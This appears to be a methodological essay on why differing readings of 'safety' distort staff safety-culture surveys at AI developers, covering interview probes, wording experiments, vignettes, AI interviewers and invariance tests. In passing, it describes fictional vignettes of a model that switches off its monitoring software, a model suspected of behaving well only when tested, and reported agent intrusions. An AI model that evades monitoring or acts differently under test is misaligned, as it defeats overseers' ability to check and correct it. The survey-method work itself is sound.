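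The recommended number of interviews depends on their aim. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong report general guidance of 5 to 15 interviews per round, and consider the quality of the interviews more important than the number. For validation, Padilla and Benítez recommend continuing until no new findings emerge, which usually takes 20 to 50 interviews. A developer could reasonably hold about 30 descriptive interviews across its teams, followed by repair rounds of about 10 interviews each.

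Thirty interviews would still give only a rough idea of how common each reading is. If three of 30 randomly chosen people had misalignment in mind, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Written probes in the survey can reach enough people to narrow that range.

### Google's interviews with its engineers

Google has used cognitive interviews to test survey questions on its own staff. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (Paradis, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google prepared questionnaires for an experiment on whether AI features help its engineers write code faster. The researchers interviewed nine full-time software engineers about questions on the coding task and the AI features. They chose both native and non-native English speakers because Google's engineers work all over the world.

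Each engineer read a question aloud, put it in their own words, explained how they would answer and gave their answer. They also read out the answer scale and suggested improvements. The researchers revised the questions after all nine interviews and tested them further in a pilot study.

A second round followed the same procedure with eight engineers, but covered different questions, about their backgrounds, their use of AI and their attitudes towards it. Engineers struggled with questions that were vague or asked two things at once, and found some answer scales unintuitive. As a result, the researchers removed one question, added one, changed two significantly, edited another slightly, and rewrote several items and answer scales. Some of the faulty questions came from published surveys that other organisations were already using.

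Google's experience shows that an AI developer can find staff for such interviews and that the results can be worth acting on. It reveals much less about how staff interpret an ambiguous word, because the researchers published the changes they made but not the different ways engineers had interpreted each question. The samples were also small, so each round had a roughly 40% chance of missing an interpretation held by 10% of engineers. Because every interviewee was a software engineer, the study couldn't show whether lawyers or policy staff would have understood the questions differently.

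Asking the engineers for improvements to the questionnaire was a questionable way to learn how people interpret "safety". Cibelli Hibben and de Jong advise against asking interviewees to critique a questionnaire, because interviewees don't know what its designers are trying to measure. For example, an alignment researcher might suggest replacing "safety" with "alignment", which would fit the researcher's own interpretation but confuse respondents who interpret the word differently.

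Cognitive interviews with software workers elsewhere have also exposed ambiguous survey wording. *EmpathiSEr* (Gunatilake, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire on empathy in software teams. After 186 practitioners had commented on the items and six experts had reviewed them, six more practitioners thought aloud as they answered. They found "imagining myself in their shoes" vague, and noted that "heavy workload" could mean, for example, too many tasks or tasks beyond a person's skills. The researchers reworded some items and dropped those that most of the interviewees couldn't relate to or interpret clearly. The earlier reviewers had missed the ambiguity of "heavy workload", so experts at an AI company could easily overlook the ambiguity of "safety".

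### Staff who don't trust the interviewer

Employees who edit their survey answers out of fear or loyalty may do the same in a cognitive interview. Explaining why they think managers sacrifice safety to meet launch dates is riskier than admitting that a question about coding tools is confusing. They may not trust an interviewer who works for the company. With an outside interviewer, they may worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, especially after the firings at OpenAI.

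Interviewers can reduce the risk by not asking employees what they answered. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong describe a procedure in which people answer a questionnaire in private and then discuss only how they understood it. An employee could say "I was thinking about whether models evade monitoring, and about the executives" without revealing whether they rated the executives favorably. However, researchers then can't tell whether people who understand a question differently also answer it differently.

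The example probe is the most likely to draw out a secret, so the protocol lets people leave out names and details. A coder needs only a description like "a problem with a filter". Reports should leave out even anonymous stories, because colleagues might recognise the one person who wrote a memo about a particular model. Padilla and Benítez's sample introduction promises that all answers will be confidential and that only the research team will see the data, but people on a team of five may doubt that anonymity is possible.

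Cibelli Hibben and de Jong also suggest switching off the recorder for sensitive questions. This may reassure people, but it leaves no transcript for a second coder to check. As a compromise, the interviewer could write down only what the employee said about the meaning of "safety" and let the employee correct the note before the interview ends.

Interviewers can find out whether an item is too sensitive for people to answer honestly by asking how others would respond to it. In a study of mental health questions in Saudi Arabia, such indirect probes identified a topic as sensitive more often than direct ones did. An interviewer at an AI developer could ask, "Do you think people here would answer this one honestly?" Indirect questions are less suitable for finding out what "safety" means to someone, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their understanding of a word.

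Confidentiality agreements are less of an obstacle if the company cooperates. It could give staff written permission to discuss the survey's wording with outside interviewers and state which subjects remain off limits. Without that cooperation, researchers could approach employees directly, as Gunatilake and colleagues did through LinkedIn and personal contacts. But those interviews were about empathy, and AI company staff might be much less willing to talk about safety without their employer's approval.

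A company could test how much the choice of interviewer matters by randomly assigning employees to an interviewer from inside or outside the company and comparing their answers. If employees mentioned misaligned models more often to outsiders, one explanation would be that they feared the company, but meeting an outsider might also have made them think of bigger dangers. To separate these explanations, the company could have everyone complete the questionnaire before learning who would interview them.

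## Checking interpretation within the survey itself

Thirty interviews give only a rough idea of how common each reading of "safety" is. A company can get a better estimate by checking how everyone who takes the survey interprets the word.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written probe | An open question after an item | Staff write what they had in mind, and coders sort the replies | The share of staff with each reading | Blank or vague replies |
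| Response-Process-Evaluation | A statement of what the item should mean | Small batches of people explain the item, and researchers revise it and try again | The percentage who understood the final version | Passing an item on too few replies |
| Wording experiment | Two or more versions of an item | Each employee gets one version at random | The difference in average answers | Different readings that produce equal averages |
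| Anchoring vignettes | Short fictional cases | Staff rate the cases and their own company on one scale | The company's position relative to the cases | Staff judging the cases by different hazards |
| Response times | The time each person spends on each item | Analysts compare people and items | Signs of carelessness or difficulty | Several explanations for the same time |
| AI interviewer | An interview guide and a language model | The model asks follow-up questions | Fuller accounts of what people meant | Leading questions and guarded replies |

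### Written probes

After an employee answers the launch-date item, the next screen could ask, "Which risks, if any, did you have in mind?" Survey researchers call this web probing. In *Web probing*, Behr, Meitinger and colleagues (2017) call a question like this a specific probe because it asks which examples came to mind. They also describe comprehension probes, which ask what a term means, and category-selection probes, which ask why someone chose a particular answer.

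For "safety", the specific probe is probably the best of these, because people may define the word more broadly than they use it.

Coders can sort the replies using the same codes as for cognitive interviews, which shows the company how common each reading is. Since each reply comes with a ticked box, the company also learns whether people with different readings gave different answers.

*Pretesting Survey Questions Via Web Probing* (Lenzner and Neuert, 2017) compared written probes with interviews by testing four items from an international survey on 508 people online and 20 people face to face, all in Germany. Both methods led to the same revisions. One item asked about voting in "national elections", but 53% of the online group and 55% of the interviewees had also thought of other elections.

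The share of people found to be unfamiliar with the term "civil disobedience" was 5% online and 30% in interviews. Lenzner and Neuert suggest that interviewees often admitted they were unsure before guessing, while people online went straight to answering the probe. Written probes may therefore miss employees who don't know what "safety" means in an item but can think of something to write.

On three of the four items, people who misread the question tended to answer it differently. People who associated civil disobedience with violence, for instance, were more likely to rate the right to engage in it as unimportant.

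Some people don't answer probes properly. Lenzner and Neuert got no meaningful reply in 14% of cases, because people skipped the probe, wrote something unintelligible or very short, or copied a definition from the web. Behr and colleagues report that an average of 9% of replies across 30 questions weren't meaningful, but up to 30% weren't when people knew little about the topic and weren't motivated.

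Suppose 500 employees take a survey, 430 give usable replies to the probe, and 43 of those, or 10%, mention misalignment. The share of all 500 who had misalignment in mind could then be anywhere from 8.6%, if none of the other 70 did, to 22.6%, if all of them did. The high figure is conceivable, since an alignment researcher who fears being identified has a good reason to leave the box empty.

Nobody can follow up on a vague survey answer such as "the usual evals". A company could avoid such answers by offering a checklist of the hazards that came up in interviews. Behr and colleagues mention that some researchers use such closed probes to count how common interview findings are. But a checklist can make people think of hazards they hadn't considered, as a leading probe does in an interview.

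Probes can also affect the rest of the survey, because people who expect to explain themselves may start answering differently. Behr and colleagues used up to eight or nine probes in a 15-minute survey without obvious problems, but they consider the effect on other answers an open question. A company with 1,000 respondents and ten items could probe each person on two randomly chosen items and get up to 200 replies per item. It could also leave some people unprobed and check whether their answers differ.

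Probes can also explain odd results after a survey has finished. Behr and colleagues describe a study in which statistical tests had shown that an item about "social security benefits" wasn't comparable across countries. Written probes showed that this was because many Mexican respondents thought the item was about crime and public security.

### The Response-Process-Evaluation method

Written probes can also show whether a revised item works better than the old one. *Validity and Validation* (Wolf, 2022) sets out rules for making this comparison, called the Response-Process-Evaluation method, which Wolf developed with Ann Taves.

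The researchers first write down what an item is supposed to mean, then give the item to five people, who answer it, put it in their own words, define its key term and describe an example. At least two coders independently judge whether each person understood the item, based on all of that person's replies. If the item seems to work, the researchers give the same version to five new people. Otherwise they revise it and start again, or drop it. Wolf tentatively recommends accepting an item once 20 people have evaluated the final version and at least 80% of them understood it or probably did. Replies that are too vague to judge don't count towards the percentage.

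One of Wolf's items originally asked whether people had had an experience of love or compassion that stood out. One person said yes because she was compassionate by nature, although the researchers wanted a particular event. The researchers removed "love", but some people then described compassion they had received or witnessed. Wolf estimates that about a quarter of respondents would have misunderstood this version. The final version asked about "a specific experience in which I felt compassion for the suffering of others", and 19 of 20 people understood it.

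The researchers had also assumed that "love" and "compassion" needed no definition, until they disagreed about how to code the replies. Coders at an AI developer would likewise disagree about "safety" unless the company first decided which hazards the item covered.

Taves, Ihm and colleagues (2023), in *The Inventory of Nonordinary Experiences (INOE)*, used the method on 60 items about unusual experiences, in English in the United States and in Hindi in India. They raised the threshold to 85% in both countries, and 38 items passed. Two of the 38 needed six English versions to pass.

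An item can pass even if most of the people who misunderstood it gave the same answer. In India, 17 of 20 people understood an item about seeing faces in objects, but the three who didn't were all among the seven who answered "no". If nearly everyone at a company agrees with the launch-date item, the few who disagree will attract the most attention, so researchers should check separately how many of them understood it.

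Twenty people is also a small sample. An item that only 70% of staff understand has about a 24% chance of passing Wolf's test, which requires 16 out of 20. Under the 85% rule, which requires 17, the chance is still 11%. And if all 20 people come from product teams, a pass is little evidence of how alignment researchers read the item. Since each version needs new people, the survey's designers could run out of people on a small alignment team before finding a wording that worked.

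### Wording experiments

In a wording experiment, a company randomly gives each employee one of several versions of an item, such as:

- "Safety is never sacrificed to meet a launch date."
- The same sentence after a definition: "By 'safety' we mean preventing large-scale harm from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend."
- "Protection against misaligned models is never sacrificed to meet a launch date."

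Random assignment makes the groups similar on average. If their average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must have made the difference. The average for "safety" alone is

M = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …

where each p is the share of staff with a particular reading, and each m is the average answer of the people who have it. Suppose half the staff think of content filters and give an average of 4.2 out of 5, and half think of misaligned models and give 2.8. The overall average is 3.5. If the version about misaligned models averages 2.8 across all staff, the gap of 0.7 shows that the vaguer wording was hiding a poor opinion of how the company handles misalignment.

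Equal averages don't show that people read the two versions the same way. Suppose the "safety" version averages 3.5 because employees who take "safety" to mean filters give high scores and those who take it to mean misalignment give low ones. If the company also tries a version about misuse and it averages 3.5, an analyst might conclude that employees take "safety" to mean preventing misuse, although none of them do.

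The analyst should therefore also look at the spread of answers. Answers about misuse might cluster around 3 and 4, while answers about "safety" would include more 2s and 5s. A written probe after each version would give better evidence, because it would show directly whether the wording changed what people had in mind.

Averages can also differ for reasons other than interpretation. Naming misaligned models might remind employees of a recent incident, or make them more nervous about criticising the company. A definition may have too little effect because people skip it or, as in the study of smoking questions, still misunderstand the question after reading it.

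Small companies may not have enough staff for a wording experiment. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a company needs about 250 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points at the usual 5% significance level. Three versions would need about 750 people.

### Anchoring vignettes

Even employees who read "safety" in the same way may use the answer scale differently. A lenient person might tick "agree" for anything short of a disaster, and a strict one only for near perfection. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed correcting for this with anchoring vignettes, which are short fictional cases that every respondent rates. In their surveys, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, even though Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of power. Mexico ranked higher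 once the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the fictional characters.

An AI developer could use these two vignettes:

- **Larch:** A week before a launch, testers at Larch find that its new model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. Managers postpone the launch until the testers have fixed the problem and repeated the tests.
- **Alder:** A week before a launch, testers at Alder find that its new model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. Managers launch on time and ask the testers to look into the problem afterwards.

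Employees rate how far they agree that "safety is never sacrificed to meet a launch date" at Larch, at Alder and at their own company. Suppose a lenient employee and a strict one both give their own company 4 out of 5. The lenient employee gives Alder 4 and Larch 5, while the strict one gives Alder 1 and Larch 3. Researchers can convert each employee's rating of their own company to a new scale: 1 for below Alder, 2 for level with Alder, 3 for between the two, 4 for level with Larch and 5 for above Larch. The lenient employee's 4 becomes a 2, and the strict employee's 4 becomes a 5.

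One of the correction's two assumptions is response consistency, which means that each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for their own company. Fear and loyalty can break this assumption, because an employee who adds two points to their employer's score has no reason to do the same for Alder. Vignettes therefore can't remove the effect of self-censorship.

Vignette equivalence means that, apart from random error, everyone understands each vignette in the same way and judges it on the same dimension. Ambiguity about "safety" can make this untrue. A content policy specialist who takes "safety" to mean preventing disallowed output may regard the monitoring problem as an ordinary bug. The specialist gives Alder a 4 because the story mentions no harmful content, and also gives their own company a 4 because its filters are good. The correction changes their company's score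 to a 2, as if the specialist thought it no more careful than a company that launches a model known to switch off its monitoring.

Vignettes can correct for how strictly people judge a hazard only if everyone is judging the same hazard. Another specialist might recognise Alder's safety problem because the vignette describes it, but still think of filters when rating their own company. The corrected score would then compare the company's filters with Alder's handling of misalignment.

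Researchers can check for problems with interpretation by counting the respondents who rate Alder at least as highly as Larch. A low count is only mildly reassuring, because Larch is obviously the more careful company, and respondents can see that without agreeing on what "safety" means.

### Response times

Most online survey tools can record how long a person spends on each screen. An employee who answers the nine-word launch-date item in half a second has almost certainly not read it. Behr and colleagues similarly treat a reply to a written probe as missing if it took less than two seconds.

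Slower answers are harder to interpret. An employee who takes 20 seconds may be choosing between several meanings of "safety", trying to remember a launch, translating from English, wondering whether the survey is anonymous, or talking to a colleague. People also work at different speeds, so analysts should compare each person's time on an item with their usual pace.

Response times can't show how a person interprets "safety" or whether two people interpret it the same way. Someone may answer quickly because they already have an opinion or because they find the item clear. But a content policy specialist and an alignment researcher can both find the item clear and still interpret "safety" differently.

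Response times can help a company choose which items to investigate. If employees in a wording experiment take three seconds longer to answer an item that says "safety" than a version of similar length that names a hazard, the word "safety" may be making them hesitate. The company could then use a written probe to find out why.

### AI interviewers

A language model acting as an interviewer can ask follow-up questions, which a written probe can't. If an employee writes "the usual evals", the model can ask which evals, and it can do this for thousands of people at once.

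Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, randomly assigned 1,800 Americans to one of three online surveys about politics, the economy, news and work. One survey had no follow-up questions. In the second, an AI system sorted people's replies into categories and asked them to confirm its choices. In the third, the AI asked for more detail or a more relevant answer. It could ask only one follow-up per question.

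Follow-ups asking people to say more made their answers to opinion questions more specific and led them to give more reasons. They also lengthened the survey from an average of three minutes to six. The extra text mostly resembled what other people had already written, so the follow-ups may have added detail rather than new ideas. An employee who mentioned filters might likewise say more about them without revealing whether they had thought of any other hazard.

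Asking people to confirm a category was riskier. People who explained their views of the economy accepted 96% of the categories that the AI system assigned, but human coders agreed with only 67%. Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to people's tendency to say yes. If an AI interviewer asked employees "So you were thinking of content moderation?", that would be a leading question.

AI interviewers don't always ask good questions. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024) compared five AI-led interviews of students with six led by other students. The AI system broke the interviewing guidelines an average of 72 times per interview, and the student interviewers 64 times. The AI system accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up on surprising or unclear answers, though following up is the main reason a company would use one. The student interviewers accounted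 for 75% of the cases in which an interviewer suggested an answer. Eleven interviews are too few to give reliable rates.

Instructions alone may not control how an AI interviewer asks questions. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), researchers told an AI interviewer to ask one question at a time, but in 28.7% of the turns where it asked a question, the question had several parts. An employee who is asked about risks and managers together may answer only one part. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes a more controlled system, in which researchers write the main questions and the AI interviewer adds only the follow-ups. A company could use this design to ask everyone the same neutral question before the AI interviewer says anything of its own.

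A larger experiment, also called *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people can find AI interviews acceptable. An AI system interviewed 571 people in Germany about migration, and they were randomly assigned to speak, type or choose between the two. Those who finished rated the interview at least as highly as an ordinary questionnaire. However, completion rates differed between the groups, and the ratings exclude people who gave up.

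The researchers had developed their prompts for GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the study, and the researchers tested it too, but its interviews strayed off topic and included too many follow-up questions, so they kept GPT-4o. All of these experiments used models that are now out of date, and current ones may produce better interviews. But a company that switches models between annual surveys could mistake the effects of the switch for a change in its staff's views.

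### Confiding in the employer's own model

Staff at an AI developer may have reasons not to confide in an AI interviewer. Their employer may have built the model, and administrators may be able to read the conversations. No published experiment appears to have tested how these concerns affect what staff say. Participants in Barari's study discussed the news and the economy with a survey firm's chatbot, so they had much less to fear.

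A conversation can reveal more about an employee's identity than a ticked box, because it contains their writing style and examples. A good interviewer increases this risk by asking for details. An employee who mentions a delayed test might feel safe until the AI interviewer asks which model it was, because the answer could identify a team of five. After the firings at OpenAI, some employees may not want to take that risk, whatever the company promises.

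Alignment researchers have another reason to be cautious if the interviewer is a model they study. A researcher who suspects that the model behaves well only when tested may not want to explain that suspicion to it, especially if the company might train later models on the conversation.

Using a competitor's model would be no better, because employees could reveal company secrets to a rival. Outside researchers could instead run an openly available model on their own computers. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) reports 246 AI-led interviews about how employees use language models at work, so locally run models can handle a workplace study of that size. But employees would still have to believe that their managers couldn't get the transcripts.

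The model may also be biased about what "safety" means. If it learned in training to associate the word with disallowed content, it might steer people towards content moderation. Researchers can check for this before the survey by giving the model a vague reply, such as "I was thinking about our tests", several hundred times and counting how often each hazard appears in its follow-up questions.

A company could test whether staff hold back by using the same model and questions for everyone but randomly varying who runs the interview and who can read the transcripts. It would have to tell employees truthfully which arrangement they were in. If those assigned to the company's own system skipped more questions or mentioned fewer misaligned models, distrust of the employer would be a likely explanation.

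## How different readings distort comparisons between teams, companies and years

A safety culture survey score depends both on how well employees think their company handles safety and on how many of them have each hazard in mind when they answer. A company will want to compare its score with last year's, and a regulator may want to compare it with a rival's. Both will take a higher score as a sign that employees think better of their company's handling of safety, but a difference in which hazards employees have in mind can outweigh a difference in opinion.

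### Two companies whose employees agree

The formula for the average answer in a wording experiment also works for a team or a company:

M = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃ + p₄m₄

As before, p is the share of staff who read "safety" in a given way, and m is that group's average answer. Suppose employees of two invented companies, A and B, answer the launch-date item on a five-point scale.

| Reading | Average answer at both companies | Share of staff at A | Share of staff at B |
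|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 4.5 | 50% | 10% |
| Reliability | 4.0 | 30% | 10% |
| Misuse | 3.8 | 15% | 20% |
| Catastrophic misalignment | 2.5 | 5% | 60% |

Company A averages 0.50 × 4.5 + 0.30 × 4.0 + 0.15 × 3.8 + 0.05 × 2.5, or about 4.15. Company B averages 3.11. That gap is large for a five-point scale, but people who have the same hazard in mind give the same average answer at both companies. The gap may exist only because Company A employs more product engineers and Company B more alignment researchers. A journalist who saw only the averages could easily write that Company A's staff trust their company far more.

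Suppose B is the more careful company, and under every reading its employees rate it half a point higher than A's employees rate A. B's average rises to 3.61, which is still well below A's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A regulator who inspected the company with the lower score would inspect B, the more careful one.

An analyst who knows the shares can split the gap between the companies into two parts:

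M_A − M_B = Σ (p_A − p_B) × (m_A + m_B)/2 + Σ (m_A − m_B) × (p_A + p_B)/2

The sum before the plus sign is the part due to different shares, and the sum after it is the part due to different answers. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955 for comparing rates, such as death rates, between populations with different age structures. A still leads the improved B by 0.535 points. Different shares contribute +1.035 to that lead and different answers contribute −0.5, so B would be ahead if the two companies had the same mix of readings.

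The formula averages the two companies' figures because the split can otherwise depend on which company the analyst starts from. If B's only advantage were a full extra point on misalignment, A would lead by 0.435. When the analyst uses A's answers to value the difference in shares, shares account for +1.035 of that lead and answers for −0.6. With B's answers, the figures are +0.485 and −0.05. Averaging gives +0.76 and −0.325. This is a reasonable convention, though the data can't show that it is the right one.

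Different readings of "safety" don't change a company's score if its employees rate every hazard alike. If both companies have the same rating for each hazard, their scores can't differ by more than the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated hazards, which is two points here. No frontier AI developer has published its ratings by hazard or the share of employees who have each hazard in mind, so the size of the distortion in a real survey is unknown.

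The same arithmetic applies to teams within one company. If A and B were two departments, the one full of alignment researchers would score a point lower even if both viewed every hazard identically, and its manager might have to explain a "culture problem". Hiring can also lower a company's score. Suppose A has 400 employees and recruits 100 alignment researchers, who all take "safety" to mean misalignment and give an average of 2.5. The company's score falls from 4.15 to 3.82, although nobody has changed their mind and the company may have hired the researchers to make its models safer.

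### Why sorting the answers afterwards is not enough

With a written probe, the analyst would know which hazard each person had in mind. The analyst could then compare only people with the same reading, or recalculate both scores as if the companies had the same share of each reading. Weighting each reading at 25% gives 3.7 for A and 4.2 for the improved B, which recovers B's half-point lead.

This works in the example because people with different readings differ only in the hazard they are rating. Real employees choose their own readings, and those who think of misalignment differ in other ways from those who think of filters. The people who think of misalignment may know more about failed tests or have stricter standards.

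Suppose that at two other companies, C and D, alignment researchers would rate their company's handling of misalignment 2.5 and everyone else would rate it 3.5, because only the researchers have seen the worst test results. At C, only alignment researchers take "safety" to mean misalignment, so the average among employees with that reading is 2.5. At D, the chief executive has just given a talk about misaligned models, and half the employees with that reading now come from other teams, so the average is 3.0. The analyst finds D half a point ahead on misalignment, although employees in the same roles have the same opinions at both companies.

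Sorting survey answers by the hazard each employee had in mind gives the average answer only among people who happened to think of that hazard. A fair comparison needs the average answer that all staff, or the same kinds of staff at each company, would give if they were thinking of it. The analyst could compare alignment researchers at one company with those at another, but that requires asking people which team they are on, and some of them will then worry about being identified.

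Nervous employees make the problem worse when they choose a reading of "safety" that lets them give a higher rating. Suppose ten alignment researchers would rate their company's handling of misalignment 2 and another ten would rate it 3. If eight of the first ten are nervous and answer about content filters instead, the average among those who answer about misalignment rises from 2.5 to 2.83. That average is too high even if the analyst correctly identifies which reading each person used.

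Coding errors distort the averages for uncommon readings most. Suppose 200 people at A answer the survey, and 100 of them think of content moderation and 10 of misalignment. If coders mistakenly put five of the 100 into the misalignment group, the misalignment group's average rises from 2.5 to about 3.2. Even with perfect coding, an average of ten answers with a standard deviation of 1.2 points would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points in either direction.

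A wording experiment avoids the selection problem because the company randomly assigns the hazard each person rates. Sorting is still useful for checking whether a gap between two companies could be due to different mixes of readings.

### What a fair comparison requires

Psychologists call the condition for comparing groups measurement invariance. It holds when people with the same level of the construct have the same expected answers, whatever group they belong to. If η (eta) is an employee's level of the construct, X is an answer and g is the employee's group, invariance of the expected answers means that

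E(X | η, g) = E(X | η)

In other words, once η is known, learning which company someone works for shouldn't change the answer we expect from them, but at A and B it does. If an employee at A and an employee at B have the same opinion of how their companies handle each hazard, the one at A still has the higher expected answer, because that employee is probably thinking of filters and the one at B of misaligned models.

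An item has differential item functioning (DIF) when people in different groups have the same level of the construct but different expected answers. DIF is uniform if the gap between groups is the same at every level of the construct, and non-uniform if the gap grows, shrinks or reverses across levels, as it might if the word "incident" meant something different only to employees who distrusted their managers.

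Researchers often test invariance with a factor model that has separate values for each group:

x_ij = τ_jg + λ_jg η_i + e_ij

Here λ (the loading) measures how much answers to item *j* rise when the construct rises by one unit, and τ (the intercept) is the expected answer for someone at the zero point of the scale. The analyst fits a series of increasingly strict models:

1. The same items belong to the same factors in every group (configural invariance).
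2. The loadings are also equal, so that a one-unit difference in the construct has the same effect on answers everywhere (metric invariance).
3. The intercepts are also equal, so that people at the same level give the same answers on average (scalar invariance).

If the model fits much worse after one of these steps, the analyst rejects that kind of invariance and looks for the items responsible. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, so an analyst who has established only metric invariance can compare correlations within each company but shouldn't rank the companies by their averages.

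DIF tests usually start from a single item. The analyst matches employees at A and B who have the same total survey score, then checks whether the two groups answer the item differently. If employees with a total of 35 out of 50 average 4 on the launch-date item at A and 3 at B, and the same gap appears at other totals, the item has DIF.

### How the tests can miss the problem

These tests compare items with one another, so they can't detect a shift that affects every item equally. Suppose all ten items in a survey contain the word "safety" and B's mix of readings lowers each by 1.035 points. If the loadings are equal, this looks the same as a lower η in the factor model, so the analyst finds scalar invariance and concludes that B has a weaker safety culture. Matching on total scores fails for the same reason. Two employees with a total of 35 average 3.5 per item, whichever company they work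 for and however they read "safety", so no item stands out.

Including some items without the word "safety" helps, but only partly. Suppose that six items mention safety and four ask about other things, such as whether managers reply to emails. B's readings lower scores on the six safety items by 1.035, and scores on the other four are the same at both companies. When the analyst matches employees on their total score, those at B will score about 0.41 points lower on the safety items and 0.62 points higher on the others than their matches at the other company. An analyst who removed the items with the largest apparent bias would therefore delete the four sound items and keep the ambiguous ones.

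The analyst can do better by deciding in advance which items are trustworthy and matching people only on those. The safety items would then show the full gap of 1.035. But the statistics can't show whether the gap is real, because employees at B might reply to each other's emails just as promptly and still be worse at handling danger.

Group comparisons also miss differences in how staff read "safety" when each group is split in the same way. If half the staff at both companies think of filters and half think of misaligned models, the items will have the same statistical properties at A and B. The survey would then pass every test of invariance between the companies, even though each company's score would combine answers about two different hazards.

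Analysts can look for such hidden groups with a mixture model, which estimates whether the answers come from two or more populations without data on who belongs to which. It works best when the populations answer in clearly different patterns. In the earlier ten-item example, the two halves of the staff averaged 4.2 and 2.8, and individual averages within each half would have a standard deviation of about 0.77. Two equal bell curves merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, and these are only 1.8 apart. A manager charting the scores would therefore see one broad group of employees with mixed opinions.

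Ryan and colleagues cite the psychologist Samuel Messick, who argued in 1995 that researchers should investigate whether the meanings of items stay the same "across persons, groups, and contexts". They used interviews to check this for a questionnaire about No Child Left Behind, a US law that held schools accountable for test results. They looked at whether principals and teachers understood the questions differently, and whether understanding varied with the area's income level and population density. They thought this was especially important because some schools had already lost federal funding or come under state control, which could have changed how their staff understood the questions. Researchers comparing AI developers have a similar reason to interview staff at companies that have had a serious incident and at companies that haven't.

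### Agreement within a team

Because safety culture is shared, researchers often check that members of a team agree before they average the answers into a team score. A common measure is r_wg, which compares the variance of a team's answers (s²) with the variance they would have if people chose among the options at random. That is 2 for a five-point scale, so

r_wg = 1 − s²/2

Many researchers accept an r_wg of 0.7 or more as sufficient agreement. Suppose eight members of a ten-person team choose 4 on the launch-date item and two choose 5. The variance is 0.18 and r_wg is 0.91. But five of the ten might have been thinking of content filters and five of outages, with good experiences of both. The measure shows only that they gave similar answers, not that they share a view of anything. Their answers could diverge as soon as the company's handling of outages got worse.

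Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. In the earlier example, the four truthful answers to the launch-date item were 5, 1, 4 and 3, all about the same launch. If four colleagues gave those answers, r_wg would be below zero, which researchers usually report as no agreement. A consultant might then recommend team-building, even though the four colleagues remember the same events and would agree about what happened.

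Different readings can also make a survey look better at detecting differences in culture between teams. Researchers measure this with an intraclass correlation, the fraction of the variance in answers that lies between teams. Suppose half of a company's teams take "safety" to mean filters and average 4.2, while the other half take it to mean misaligned models and average 2.8. That adds a variance of 0.49 between teams. If answers have a variance of 1.5 within teams, as single items did in the ten-item example, the intraclass correlation is 0.49/1.99, or about 0.25. That is high for a staff survey, and researchers would normally take it as evidence that each team has its own culture, but here it comes from teams defining "safety" differently.

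### When "safety" changes its meaning between surveys

In 1976, the management scholar Robert Golembiewski and two colleagues described three kinds of change that can move a score between two surveys. Alpha change is a real change in the thing the survey measures. Beta change happens when people start using the answer scale differently, for example because they have become stricter about what deserves a 5. Gamma change happens when people redefine the thing itself, for example if employees who used to associate "safety" with filters now associate it with misaligned models.

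The Hugging Face break-in could have made staff lose confidence in their managers, become harder to please, and start thinking of a different hazard. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, described the break-in as capturing public attention two months later. Any of these changes among staff might have lowered a company's score between a survey in the spring of 2026 and another in the autumn.

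The last of these could hide an improvement. Suppose company A scored 4.15 in the spring with the shares in the table above. By the autumn, 30% of staff think of content moderation, 20% of reliability, 20% of misuse and 30% of misalignment. If their opinions of how the company handles each hazard hadn't changed, the score would fall to 3.66. If the company had improved enough that employees rated it 0.3 points higher on every hazard, the score would be 3.96, still almost 0.2 lower than in the spring.

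The effect could also go the other way, because a company whose staff admire its work on misalignment would score higher if more of them thought about it. The effect would also vary between companies. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that agents operated by Anthropic and Meta had also intruded on other organisations' systems by October, so staff at those companies had incidents of their own to think about.

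All of this is possible but unconfirmed, because no AI developer has published safety culture scores from before and after the break-in, or data on what employees had in mind each time. Staff who had long used "safety" for one hazard may have kept doing so afterward.

A company can look for gamma change by including the same written probe every year and comparing the share of people who give each reading. It can also ask people in the autumn to rate the spring again. At company A, they would rate the spring 3.66 because they would now apply the autumn's readings to it. Comparing this with the autumn score of 3.96 would show the improvement of 0.3. Re-rating relies on memory, though, and people who have recently been through an incident may remember the months before it as more careless than they seemed at the time.

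The topics of safety research have also changed. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of safety papers about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) fell from 56% to 33%, while the share about robustness, defences and related topics rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 topic shares are based on only about 35 papers. The classification also used a fixed definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk, so it shows what researchers worked on but not what they meant by the word. Still, someone who joined an AI company in 2025 would probably have seen different examples of "safety research" from someone who joined in 2020.

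### AI researchers' support for safety research since 2016

The best-documented example of this problem comes from surveys of researchers who publish at AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 48% of those surveyed in 2016 wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, though later papers give 47% or 49% for the same survey. In 2019, a different team found that 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority.

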